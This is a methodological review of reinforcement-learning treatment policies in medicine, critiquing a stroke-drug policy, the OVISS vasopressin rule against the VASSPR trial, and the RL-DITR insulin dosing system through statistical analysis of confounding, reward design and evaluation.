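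The choice matters because a standard error, unlike a standard deviation, shrinks as data accumulate. VanderWeele and Ding stress that a larger sample alone cannot make the E-value of an estimate arbitrarily large, but it can when the conversion uses the standard error. In Rhee's sensitivity analysis, the same gain has an E-value of 302 if all 15 runs are treated as independent. Rhee calls the conversion non-standard and says it probably overestimates the risk ratio, but still counts 18.37 as a pass.

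Even a correctly calculated high E-value would not have shown that the gain was real. The E-value assesses only confounding by unrecorded factors and assumes that the adjustment for recorded ones is sound. Stroke severity was recorded, so the E-value would not reveal whether fitted Q-evaluation had adjusted for it badly. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, acknowledge that the measure can be misused.

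### Why subtracting prognosis should change nothing

Let X be everything recorded about a patient before the first decision, f(X) the predicted Rankin score and G the return under the raw reward. Subtracting the prediction adds γf(X)/6 to every return, so a policy π has the new value

V′(π) = V(π) + γE[f(X)]/6

V′(learned) − V′(doctors) = V(learned) − V(doctors)

The added term is the same for both policies because it depends only on how ill patients were on arrival, and both policies start with the same patients. A patient with a predicted score of 4 adds 0.66 whichever drugs she gets. The term therefore does not change which policy is best.

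Including severity in the reward is therefore harmless in itself. If the evaluation were exact, the subtraction would not have changed the gain.

Not every row of the table tests this. Rhee's replacement for the standard reward also removed the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good outcome. If the learned policy prevented one death in 100 patients, removing that penalty would lower its estimated gain by 0.003, most of the fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033. An effect that large is unlikely because only 1.7% of the patients died in hospital, but the two rewards still measure different things.

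Three other comparisons are cleaner, because on Rhee's description the rewards differ only by a function of the patient's condition at the start.

- Subtracting the predicted risk of early worsening, after prognosis had already been removed from the final reward, changed the gain from −0.0065 to 0.0025.
- The same subtraction with the raw final reward lowered the gain by about 0.004, judging from the average effects that Rhee reports.
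- Subtracting the predicted one-year score changed the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

All three changes should have been zero. One was an increase and two were decreases, and two of the three were about as large as the gains under study. Rhee reports that removing prognosis from the final reward accounts for 218.6% of the fall in the estimate from 0.0101 to 0.0025. The share exceeds 100% because the step in the first comparison, which should have had no effect, raised the estimate by 0.0090.

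### Where the change could have come from

One possibility is that the policies changed. Rhee apparently trained a new policy for each reward, and the effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% after the subtraction. Effective sample size depends on the policy, not the reward, so the new policy must have agreed more with the doctors, which also leaves less room for a gain. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) suggests why this might happen. Neural networks usually start with value estimates near zero, so adding a positive constant to every reward makes the well-documented actions look better than that starting point, and the algorithm avoids rarely used ones. Removing prognosis raised the average reward by about 0.28, which should have had this effect. This does not explain the one-year result as easily, because both of the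 rewards used there were already centred near zero.

An imperfect fit could also have caused part of the effect of severity to be counted as an effect of treatment. Suppose mild strokes lead to an average Rankin score of 1 and severe ones to 4, and that a drug has no effect. Doctors give it to 60 of 100 mild patients and 20 of 100 severe ones. A model that estimates the difference between mild and severe as 2.7 points instead of 3 leaves 0.3 points unexplained in each severe patient. Severe strokes make up 25% of the treated group and 67% of the untreated group, so the drug seems to lower disability by 0.3 × 0.42, or about 0.125 points. That is 0.021 on the reward scale, more than any gain in the table. Subtracting the severity difference before fitting the model leaves little room for this error.

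*Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) calls this regularization-induced confounding. Regularisation pulls a model's coefficients towards zero to prevent overfitting, and it can shrink the coefficients on the control variables too far. According to *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017), the problem is worst when the outcome depends mostly on the patient and only modestly on the treatment, as it does here. On this account, Rhee is right that severity produced the false gain and that subtracting severity helps, but the error came from how the model adjusted for severity, and a better model would have given the right answer with the original reward.

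The prognosis model also used 743 variables, while the policy's state had 421. Only the prognosis model included the cause of the stroke, such as a clot from the heart or a narrowed large artery. The cause affects both the choice of drug and the outcome, so it was a hidden confounder for fitted Q-evaluation, even though the registry contains it. Subtracting a prediction that uses the cause could remove some real confounding. The direct remedy would be to add such variables to the state, provided that doctors knew them when they chose the treatment.

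That condition may not hold, because doctors settle the cause only at discharge. Rhee also lists discharge disability scores and length of stay as removed from the policy's state, but not from the prognosis model. If the prognosis model kept them, its "baseline" prediction already included part of the treatment's effect by discharge. The two-line derivation would then not apply, and the subtraction could have erased a real benefit.

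Rhee does consider another form of that risk. If a model can identify patients who usually get a statin, its predictions will include some of the statin's benefit. In a test with artificial effects added to the data, about a quarter of each effect was lost, and a theoretical bound put the loss at 27%. Correcting for it raises the gain only from 0.0033 to 0.0045. But this loss, too, comes from incomplete adjustment. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain profile get a statin and it improves their score by 0.10 points. The prediction then includes 0.09 points of benefit for everyone with that profile, so treated patients do 0.01 better than predicted and untreated ones 0.09 worse, which is still a difference of 0.10.

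An experiment that Rhee does not report could separate these explanations. It would keep one learned policy fixed and run fitted Q-evaluation with the predicted prognosis alone as the reward. The prognosis reflects the patient's condition on arrival, which no treatment can improve, so the policy and the doctors should get the same value, and any difference would be error.

### How much could be noise

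The 15 estimates come from splitting the patients into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this with three random seeds. Any two training sets share most of their patients, so the estimates are not independent, and an ordinary t-test overstates their precision.

Rhee acknowledges this and says the standard error needs to increase by 12%. The usual correction for repeated cross-validation, given in the documentation of the statistics package correctR, is much larger. It replaces 1/15 in the variance with 1/15 + 1/4, where 1/4 is the size of the test set relative to the training set, which makes the standard error 2.2 times as large.

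| Result | Reported p | p with this correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.0069, standard reward | 0.048 | about 0.34 |
| Gain of 0.0101, with worsening penalty | 0.0002 | about 0.04 |
| Gain of 0.0133, one year | 0.001 | about 0.09 |
| Average effect of subtracting prognosis from the final three-month reward | 0.001 | about 0.08 |

With 14 reward designs, a strict significance threshold would be 0.0036, and none of these results meets it. Both the apparent gain and its disappearance may have been noise.

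The data also do not rule out a benefit from the policy. Rhee calls the remaining gain clinically small because it is about 2% of one Rankin point, which the paper uses as the smallest important difference. But an average gain of one point would mean that every patient improved by a whole grade. Lin and Saver (2020), in *The Minimal Clinically Important Difference for Achievement of Substantial Reperfusion*, cite the same 2017 survey for a threshold of 1.3 percentage points in a yes-or-no disability outcome. The upper confidence limit of 0.0075 after full subtraction corresponds to 4 or 5 patients in 100 improving by one point. If a third of them became independent as a result, the benefit would exceed that threshold. Rhee accepts that effects too small for this study to detect could matter across a population.

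### Checks without reinforcement learning

Rhee also estimated the effect of statins with a T-learner, which fits one outcome model to treated patients and another to untreated ones, then compares their predictions for each person. Subtracting prognosis reduced the estimated benefit by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. Among the 9,900 patients whose chance of getting a statin was between 10% and 90%, it reduced the estimated benefit by 90%.

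The cancellation also applies here, because both models predict for the same patient, so the fall does not confirm that severity in the reward was the cause. The fall is consistent with flexible models adjusting poorly for severity. It cannot be due to a changed policy, because a T-learner has no policy to retrain. However, the numbers are doubtful, because a benefit of 0.0355 equals 0.21 Rankin points, while another appendix reports an unadjusted T-learner effect of 0.006 points in the same patients.

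In a more independent check, Rhee examined whether these drugs served their main purpose, preventing another stroke, in 32,583 patients. The study compared statins with no statins, two antiplatelet drugs with other treatment, and, in patients with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, anticoagulants with none. After weighting and modelling, no treatment significantly reduced recurrent ischaemic strokes (p between 0.12 and 0.23). These results do not support the policy, but the study tested each treatment separately, not a rule for choosing among them. Some other outcomes did differ, including slightly lower mortality with two antiplatelet drugs.

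Anticoagulants even appeared to increase recurrence of any kind (p = 0.019). Rhee warns against believing this result because the patients who received anticoagulants had more severe strokes and only 527 patients did not receive them. The warning is sensible and implies that substantial confounding can remain in this registry after standard adjustment. Two further analyses, one using differences between hospitals and one using changes in practice over time, failed tests of their assumptions.

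### The six-step checklist

From this experience Rhee derives six checks for anyone who reports that a learned policy beats clinicians.

| Step | Requirement | Support from this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the policy's own value estimate if it is at least twice as large | Strong |
| 2 | Have an effective sample size of at least 10% before trusting importance sampling | Strong for the check, weaker for the exact threshold |
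| 3 | Calculate an E-value | Weak, because the conversion inflated it |
| 4 | Subtract baseline prognosis from the reward and repeat the evaluation | Good as a test of stability, but not of the cause |
| 5 | Compare with methods outside reinforcement learning | Partial |
| 6 | Check whether results hold across subgroups | Partial |

Rhee applied the list to three well-known papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and found that none reports fitted Q-evaluation. The stroke results are a reason to ask for it but not to rely on it alone, since it produced the false or unstable gain. Step 4 exposed that gain. The step works because the subtraction should make no difference, so it would be more informative with the policy held fixed.

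For step 6, Rhee found that hospitals whose doctors disagreed more with the policy seemed to have more to gain from it, but this pattern vanished once prognosis was subtracted. A difference by severity remained, with the T-learner's estimated effect 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, and Rhee suggests designing a trial around it. The supporting evidence is a 3.4-fold difference in the policies' own value estimates, which should not be relied on under step 1, and no such difference appeared in recurrent strokes.

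## A vasopressin rule from records and randomised trials of vasopressin

Rhee could check the stroke policy only against other analyses of the same registry. Randomised trials offer an outside comparison for one drug decision in septic shock, when to start vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to learn a rule for this decision. Patients whose treatment matched the rule died less often. In October 2026, a trial with 3,959 patients found no significant difference in survival between starting vasopressin early and starting it late.

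### When to add a second drug

In septic shock, the body's response to an infection widens the blood vessels so much that blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor related to adrenaline. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) lists irregular heartbeats and damage to the heart muscle among the harms of high doses. Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels in a different way, and patients in septic shock have too little of it. Adding it lets doctors use less norepinephrine.

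International guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. They mention starting it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min), but this range reflects doctors' habits, not trial results. Starting earlier might spare patients the harms of high norepinephrine doses, but it also gives an expensive drug to people who might have recovered without it. Vasopressin also has its own risks, such as poor blood flow to the fingers or gut.

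### What the OVISS rule recommends

Kalimouttou and colleagues learned their rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers divided up to 120 hours of each stay into one-hour steps and described each step by 14 changing measurements and treatments. The only decision at each step was whether to start vasopressin. The rule does not cover the dose or when to stop.

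They kept 628 patients from the same hospitals for internal validation. For external validation they used 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, in three sets of records: MIMIC-IV from Boston, eICU-CRD from 208 hospitals across the United States, and the records of a group of 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The doses and times in the table are medians at the start of vasopressin.

| External records | Patients started on vasopressin: doctors / rule | Norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min: doctors / rule | Hours since shock began: doctors / rule |
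|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31% / 87% | 0.37 / 0.20 | 5 / 4 |
| MIMIC-IV | 49% / 87% | 0.28 / 0.16 | 4 / 5 |
| eICU-CRD | 20% / 89% | 0.68 / 0.35 | 6 / 3 |
| Pennsylvania | 24% / 87% | 0.60 / 0.20 | 6 / 4 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues describe the rule as recommending vasopressin more often and earlier. It would give the drug to nearly three times as many patients, but it would start only an hour sooner overall, and in MIMIC-IV an hour later. The medians also describe different patients, because the rule's group includes thousands of people who never received vasopressin, many of them less ill. The group's lower norepinephrine dose therefore partly reflects whom the rule treats, not just when. The rule also doesn't work like a fixed threshold, since a quarter of the patients it would treat would already be on more than 0.45 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine when it started vasopressin.

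The reward may explain why the rule recommends vasopressin so often. It combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. They warn that small rewards can add up hour by hour until they outweigh the penalty for death. Vasopressin is especially likely to bring such rewards because it reliably lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. Twenty extra hourly reductions would add about as many points as preventing a death. A program could therefore learn to recommend vasopressin for almost everyone even if the drug prevented no deaths.

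Kalimouttou and colleagues also tried a reward that weighted every component equally, and the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, and propose testing the opposite, a reward in which the smaller components can never outweigh a death.

### The estimated link with mortality

The rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). The difference was 15 points among the internal validation patients, with an interval from −48 to 129. These are points of the combined reward, so they cannot be converted into lives saved.

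The usual problem of few matching patients applies here. Doctors started vasopressin in 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but they started it in the recommended hour in only 338 of them. Those 338 are fewer than 4% of the external patients for whom the rule recommended the drug. The main article gives no effective sample size.

A second method produced the result that drew most attention. For each hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared patients whose treatment matched the rule with patients whose treatment did not, using weights to adjust for recorded differences. The odds of death were lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died in hospital. As a rough guide, applying the odds ratio to that figure gives a mortality of 36%.

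CHEST Physician reported the result under the headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* and described the comparison as being with usual care, although both groups received usual care, which happened to match the rule in only one of them. In the same article, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

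The estimate also depended on modelling choices that have little to do with medicine. The odds ratio rose to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) when the discount factor was 0.95 instead of 0.99. The association was also no longer significant when the model used two-hour time steps instead of one-hour steps.

One secondary result looks too precise. The odds ratio for starting kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, was 0.47, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.49. Only about 1,470 external patients started this therapy after shock began. With so few events, the interval should be no narrower than about 0.42 to 0.52, so the analysis probably understated its uncertainty.

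Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for hidden confounding in several ways, including calculating an E-value, which was 1.46. The same calculation gives about 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. Both values are low, so a fairly weak hidden confounder could explain the whole association.

They also ran two falsification tests, which look for an association where there should be none. In the first, they checked whether matching the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. They found no link, but this test could hardly have found one, because patients with, for example, an abscess that surgeons drained too late would die more often in odd and even hours alike.

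The second test replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock begins. Matching this rule was not linked to lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is reassuring only if a uniform early start has no benefit, and whether it has one was part of what doctors wanted to know. The result also fits poorly with the popular summary of OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier is better.

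Finally, they compared the learned rule with three simple ones, all of which did worse than the doctors. One starts vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and another after at least 12 hours of shock. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin too late to be a serious comparison. They suggest starting it at a norepinephrine dose above 0.25 µg/kg/min, a lactate above 2 mmol/L or six hours of shock. Without a comparison against rules like these, nobody can tell whether using 14 measurements improves on a simple rule.

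### What records from other hospitals can test

External validation is good at detecting some faults. A rule that had merely fitted the chance outcomes of 3,608 Californians, or that relied on one hospital's charting habits, would be unlikely to show the same association in Boston and Pennsylvania. Doctors in the California hospitals also started vasopressin at a much lower median norepinephrine dose than those in Pennsylvania (0.14 versus 0.6 µg/kg/min), so a confounder peculiar to one hospital's routine would probably not produce the same association in both places.

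This would not rule out a confounder that works the same way everywhere. OVISS had no data on where a patient's infection was or how soon doctors removed or drained it (source control). Suppose that teams who achieve source control promptly also add vasopressin sooner, and that the timing of vasopressin does not affect survival. Each of two hospitals has 100 patients with prompt source control and 100 with delayed source control. At each hospital, treatment matches the rule for 60 of the patients with prompt source control and 40 of those with delayed source control.

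| Hospital | Mortality with prompt / delayed source control | Deaths when treatment matched the rule | Deaths when it did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 55% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.81 |
| B, with less severe cases | 20% / 40% | 28 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 0.83 |

A rule learned at hospital A would appear to work at hospital B, and at any other hospital where good care clusters in this way. Adjusting for hospital characteristics does not help, because the difference is between patients in the same hospital. Kalimouttou and colleagues made that adjustment in the Pennsylvania records and obtained an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

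The same processing error can also appear in every dataset. The researchers divided all four sets of records into one-hour steps and averaged the measurements within each step, so any look-ahead bias would affect the Boston records as much as the California ones.

Adherence can easily look beneficial, even when the rule is quite different. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) examined 155 patients at a single centre whose protocol told doctors to start vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. In-hospital mortality was 31% among patients treated according to the protocol and 53% among the others. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (interval 1.08 to 4.85).

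The make-up of the two groups suggests why. Of the 57 patients whose treatment departed from the protocol, 38 had reached the threshold without getting vasopressin, so these 38 were all on a high dose of norepinephrine. Of the 98 treated according to the protocol, about 63 received no vasopressin, evidently because they never reached the threshold. Many patients therefore counted as treated according to the protocol because they were less ill. The analysis adjusted for several measures of severity, but de Nadal warns that confounding may remain and draws no causal conclusion.

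### What the earlier trials had tested

The Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST) compared low-dose vasopressin plus norepinephrine with norepinephrine alone. It was double-blind, and its main analysis covered 778 patients, 396 of them on vasopressin, according to Critical Care Reviews. The later VANISH trial compared vasopressin with norepinephrine as the initial treatment. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, which summarises both trials, vasopressin reduced the need for norepinephrine, but neither trial found lower mortality overall.

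Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and related drugs, and say that the benefit in OVISS was larger than expected. The OVISS figure of 0.81 is an odds ratio, so comparing it directly with 0.95 exaggerates the gap. At 41% mortality, it corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88. The pooled trial estimate implies a fall in mortality from 41% to 39%, with a range from 36% to 43%. The OVISS estimate implies 36%, at the optimistic end of that range.

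One can read this as a warning that the larger gain in the records comes at least partly from confounding. Randomised groups do not differ systematically in source control or in how attentive their doctors are, and in those groups the benefit is small or absent.

Alternatively, vasopressin may help only when the right patients receive it early enough. VASST did not test this, since patients began the study drug an average of 11.9 hours after meeting the entry criteria, as NEJM Clinician notes. Among patients with less severe shock, who needed under 15 µg of norepinephrine per minute, 26.5% died within 28 days on vasopressin and 35.7% on norepinephrine alone (p = 0.05). For an 80 kg patient, 15 µg per minute is 0.19 µg/kg/min, almost exactly the median norepinephrine dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin.

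But this is a subgroup of a trial with no overall effect, and the test of whether the drug worked differently in mild and severe shock gave p = 0.10. VANISH also weakens the argument about timing. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, its patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, lower than under the OVISS rule, and mortality still did not fall. Early vasopressin had therefore been tried, but no trial had compared an early start with a late one or used a model to select patients.

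Other studies of records disagree about whether starting vasopressin early lowers mortality. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes one in which starting within six hours was linked to lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.57 to 0.83). Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports higher mortality among patients who were on more norepinephrine or had higher lactate when vasopressin was started, and concludes that severity mattered and exact timing did not. Patients who start late have often deteriorated first, so higher mortality among them could be due to the delay or to how ill they already were.

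### A re-analysis of two of the same databases

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, returned to MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD with a simpler question. Their analysis imitated a trial with a single decision. All patients began norepinephrine within three hours of shock onset. They compared patients who received nothing else in those hours with patients who also received vasopressin or epinephrine (adrenaline), excluding those who had moved to comfort care beforehand. They used doubly robust estimation and fitted its models on different patients from those whose results they estimated.

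In MIMIC-IV, 53.8% of patients given vasopressin died in hospital, against 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. The vasopressin group was much sicker at the start, with a median norepinephrine dose of 0.38 µg/kg/min against 0.15. After adjustment, nearly all of the 16-percentage-point difference disappeared. The table shows the estimated changes in 14-day hospital mortality, in percentage points. Negative numbers favour the added drug.

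| Added drug | MIMIC-IV, 2,415 patients | eICU-CRD, 568 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin | +1.60 (−7.79 to +5.47) | +6.36 (−30.19 to +25.20) |
| Epinephrine | −9.66 (−19.36 to −0.11) | +0.73 (−26.10 to +28.44) |

The apparent benefit of epinephrine in Boston did not reappear in the second database. External replication kept a borderline result from being accepted as a discovery, but it did not refute the result, because the eICU-CRD interval is wide enough to include both a 10-point reduction and an increase.

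The analysis found no benefit from vasopressin, but its interval in MIMIC-IV includes the reduction of about 5 points that OVISS implies. Zhang and colleagues call this comparison the most exposed to confounding, since doctors typically add vasopressin when a patient is already getting worse, and they report an E-value of only 1.24. They also asked whether adding the drug in the first three hours helps on average, whereas OVISS followed decisions over five days. Their result therefore neither supports nor contradicts OVISS, but it shows that a careful analysis of much the same records can fail to find the benefit.

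### The VASSPR trial

VASSPR (Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic) compared two thresholds for starting vasopressin. Nurses started it when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. The dose of vasopressin was the same under both strategies.

Peltan and colleagues did not randomise patients one by one. They used a cluster-crossover design, in which whole hospitals switch between treatments:

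1. Chance decided which strategy each of 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho used in its first month.
2. Each hospital then changed to the other strategy every month until the trial ended.
3. Every adult who started vasopressors for septic shock belonged to the strategy in force at that hospital on that day, and stayed in that group for the analysis whatever treatment followed.

This solves the problem that OVISS could not, because whether a patient falls ill in March or April has nothing to do with how ill he looks to his doctor or how soon a surgeon drains his abscess. Each hospital also serves as its own comparison. Doctors knew which strategy was in force, but the main outcome was death within 28 days, which leaves little room for judgement.

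The trial ran from February 2024 to July 2025, and its results appeared in JAMA in October 2026. Quotidiano Sanità, in *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026), and Europa Press, in *Sepsis* (2026), reported them. Survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery did not differ significantly between the strategies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common when vasopressin was started early. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding vasopressin.

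Europa Press gives no mortality rates or confidence intervals, but the width of the interval can be roughly estimated. The trial was planned for 2,050 patients, with an expected mortality of about 33% under the later start. At that mortality, with 3,959 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference should extend about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate. If the early strategy had lowered mortality by 5 points, as a simple reading of OVISS suggests, the trial would have had about a 90% chance of finding a significant difference.

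Two features of the trial could have hidden a smaller benefit. Doctors could ignore the assigned threshold, which makes the two groups' treatment more alike. The trial also included patients who never needed 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, for whom the two strategies were identical. The planners expected about 30% of patients to be in this group.

VASSPR is a fair test of the advice to start vasopressin earlier, because its two thresholds lie on either side of the learned rule's median of 0.20, and the later one is near the 0.37 at which doctors in the OVISS records usually started. But it did not test the rule itself, under which the drug can be started below 0.1 in one patient and above 0.4 in another, depending on lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began.

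For that reason, even a clear benefit from the early start would not have shown that the rule works. It would have supported giving vasopressin earlier, which a single number on an order form could achieve. Higher mortality with the early start would have been strong evidence against a policy that extends the drug to 87% of patients. The actual result removes most of the support for starting early as a general practice and makes it more likely that confounding explains much of the gain in OVISS.

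An early start may still help some patients and harm others, so that the average hides both effects. A rule that could tell these patients apart would then save lives, but one that recommends vasopressin to almost nine patients in ten does little to separate those who need it from those who do not. To find out whether the rule's timing helps, researchers would have to randomise whether doctors receive its hourly recommendations. The Cleveland Clinic is already using software in its health records to assign patients to early or usual timing in a pilot with a planned 300 patients, *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, but that trial, too, compares starting times rather than testing a learned rule.

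## Insulin dosing from records to a trial in patients

Trials of learned treatment policies are rare. Of the 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested a policy in patients and two used simulated patients. The other 45 used only past records.

The newest sepsis research follows the same pattern. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that sepsis warning programs have helped hospitals give antibiotics sooner, but that the evidence for learned fluid policies is still mostly retrospective. Three months later, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) presented a steroid dosing policy that they had trained on MIMIC-IV and tested only on eICU-CRD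 records.

Both simulator studies in the review were about controlling blood glucose. One of the three studies in patients was too, and it tested an insulin policy called RL-DITR. Of the other two, one was about Parkinson's disease and the other was about incontinence.

### Brain stimulation and bladder training

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. Standard devices keep pulse strength constant, which drains the battery and can cause side effects. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) learned policies that adjust pulse strength based on the patient's brain activity. They tested the policies on four patients at monthly clinic visits, with a session of constant stimulation between any two sessions under a learned policy.

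The learned policies used 20% to 55% less energy. In most comparisons, tremor, hand movement, brain signals and the patients' own ratings did not differ significantly from those under constant stimulation. Gao and colleagues conclude that the treatment worked as well as before, but they ran few sessions, each lasting only 5 to 20 minutes, so they could have missed a modest loss of benefit. They would probably have noticed a complete loss, because most of the measures changed significantly when they switched the stimulation off.

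Unlike in the sepsis studies, the researchers added new sessions to the patient's dataset after each visit and used it to train the policies for the next visit. If the program had overestimated a setting, trying it on the patient would reveal the mistake within a month. The researchers could also compare off-policy estimates with results measured in the clinic. A model of each patient, learned from the records, generally ranked six policies more accurately than importance sampling did.

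Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, built an app that plans pelvic-floor exercises, drinking and toilet visits for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. Its policy was learned from the bladder diaries of 150 patients. Sixteen other men used the app for three months, and their median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day. But this kind of incontinence typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so some of the men were probably recovering anyway. The study had no control group, and Fan and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

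### How RL-DITR learned to dose insulin

Hospital patients with type 2 diabetes who need insulin usually start on a standard dose, which doctors then adjust according to glucose readings. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, which the researchers developed to recommend these adjustments. They used records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment, and divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.

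The training had two stages.

1. A patient model learned to predict a patient's next glucose level from his or her history and the next insulin dose. By feeding each prediction back into itself, it could look seven periods, or one day, ahead.
2. The policy practised on this model. It chose a dose, the model predicted the result, and the policy received a reward between −1 and 1. Any glucose level below 3.9 mmol/L, the threshold for hypoglycaemia, counted as −1. A second part of the training pulled the policy towards the doses that doctors had given.

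The second part makes extreme doses less likely, which is a sensible precaution when the patient model may be wrong. It also limits how far the policy can improve on the doctors.

The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in one test set and 2.28 in another. These errors are large relative to the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. If the model predicts 5.5 and the true level is 2.1 lower, the patient has hypoglycaemia. As with the AI Clinician's simulation, these averages also barely measure the accuracy of predictions for doses that doctors avoided.

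### Agreement with doctors and with experts

RL-DITR's doses differed from the recorded ones by an average of 1.10 units in the first test set and 1.20 in the second. This difference measures how closely the program imitated doctors, although Wang and colleagues present it as accuracy. If a doctor gave 10 units when 13 would have been better, a program that recommended 13 would have an error of 3 units, while one that copied the doctor would have an error of zero.

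The researchers also found that patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had better glucose control. This may be because these patients needed little adjustment, which could also explain the similar evidence for the AI Clinician.

A better test used new reference doses, chosen for 40 patients by three diabetes specialists, each with at least 15 years of experience. The researchers then measured how far the doses chosen by RL-DITR and by 15 other doctors were from the specialists' 226 doses.

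| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the specialists (units) |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors (1–3 years of experience) | 1.46 |
| Intermediate doctors (4–7 years) | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Senior doctors (8–20 years) | 0.95 |

This comparison can reveal doses that an expert would consider wrong, including mistakes that the program copied from less experienced doctors. But the specialists worked at one of the hospitals that had supplied the training records. A program that had learned this hospital's habits would recommend doses close to theirs even if another approach were better for patients.

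Three experts compared RL-DITR's plan with the treating doctor's for 40 cases from a hospital outside the training data, without knowing which was which. They preferred RL-DITR's plan 64.2% of the time (equivalent to 77 of 120 judgements), and 65.8% of the time (79 of 120) when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. The second review shows that their preferences were stable, but not whether the experts were right, because no patient had received RL-DITR's proposed plans.

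The researchers then connected RL-DITR to the hospital's computer system. In May 2022, three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans for 20 current patients and used the ones they approved. At first, they found about 70% of the plans acceptable. In a repeat review, after working with the system for at least two weeks, they adopted 77.5%, well above the initial adoption rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. That is plausible, but doctors' trust can grow without the doses improving.

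### Sixteen patients and no control group

The final test was a trial in 16 inpatients from June to October 2022. Doctors chose each patient's first insulin regimen. RL-DITR then recommended changes for up to five days, and a doctor confirmed or rejected them twice a day. The doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
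| Share of time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Share of time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, or very high glucose with a build-up of acids called ketones, so the trial met its goal. It could also have revealed several faults that no set of records can. If the patient model had badly overestimated how much insulin people need, some of the 16 patients would probably have spent much more time with low glucose. The trial also showed that the program could read live data and produce doses that doctors were willing to give.

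The trial could not show that RL-DITR caused the improvement, because almost any reasonable way of adjusting insulin would have helped these patients. They entered hospital with high glucose, then ate standard meals, had their glucose measured seven times a day and had their insulin adjusted daily. One of the standard rules that Wang and colleagues used for comparison adds 2 to 6 units whenever glucose before breakfast is 6.1 mmol/L or higher, so it would also keep raising the dose for a patient who starts at 11 mmol/L until glucose comes down.

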